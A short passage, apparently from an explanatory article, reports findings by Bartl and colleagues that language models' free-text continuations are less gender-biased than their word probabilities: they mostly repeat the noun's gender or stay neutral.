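The models' writing looked less biased than these probabilities. When Bartl and colleagues let them continue the English sentences freely, the models mentioned the same people again in 63 percent of the continuations, and nearly always matched the gender of the original noun. After a neutral noun, they mostly stayed neutral. The German model did much the same, often by repeating the noun. A user who writes "athletes" will therefore often get neutral wording back from a model that still assigns a much higher probability to "men" than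 to "women".
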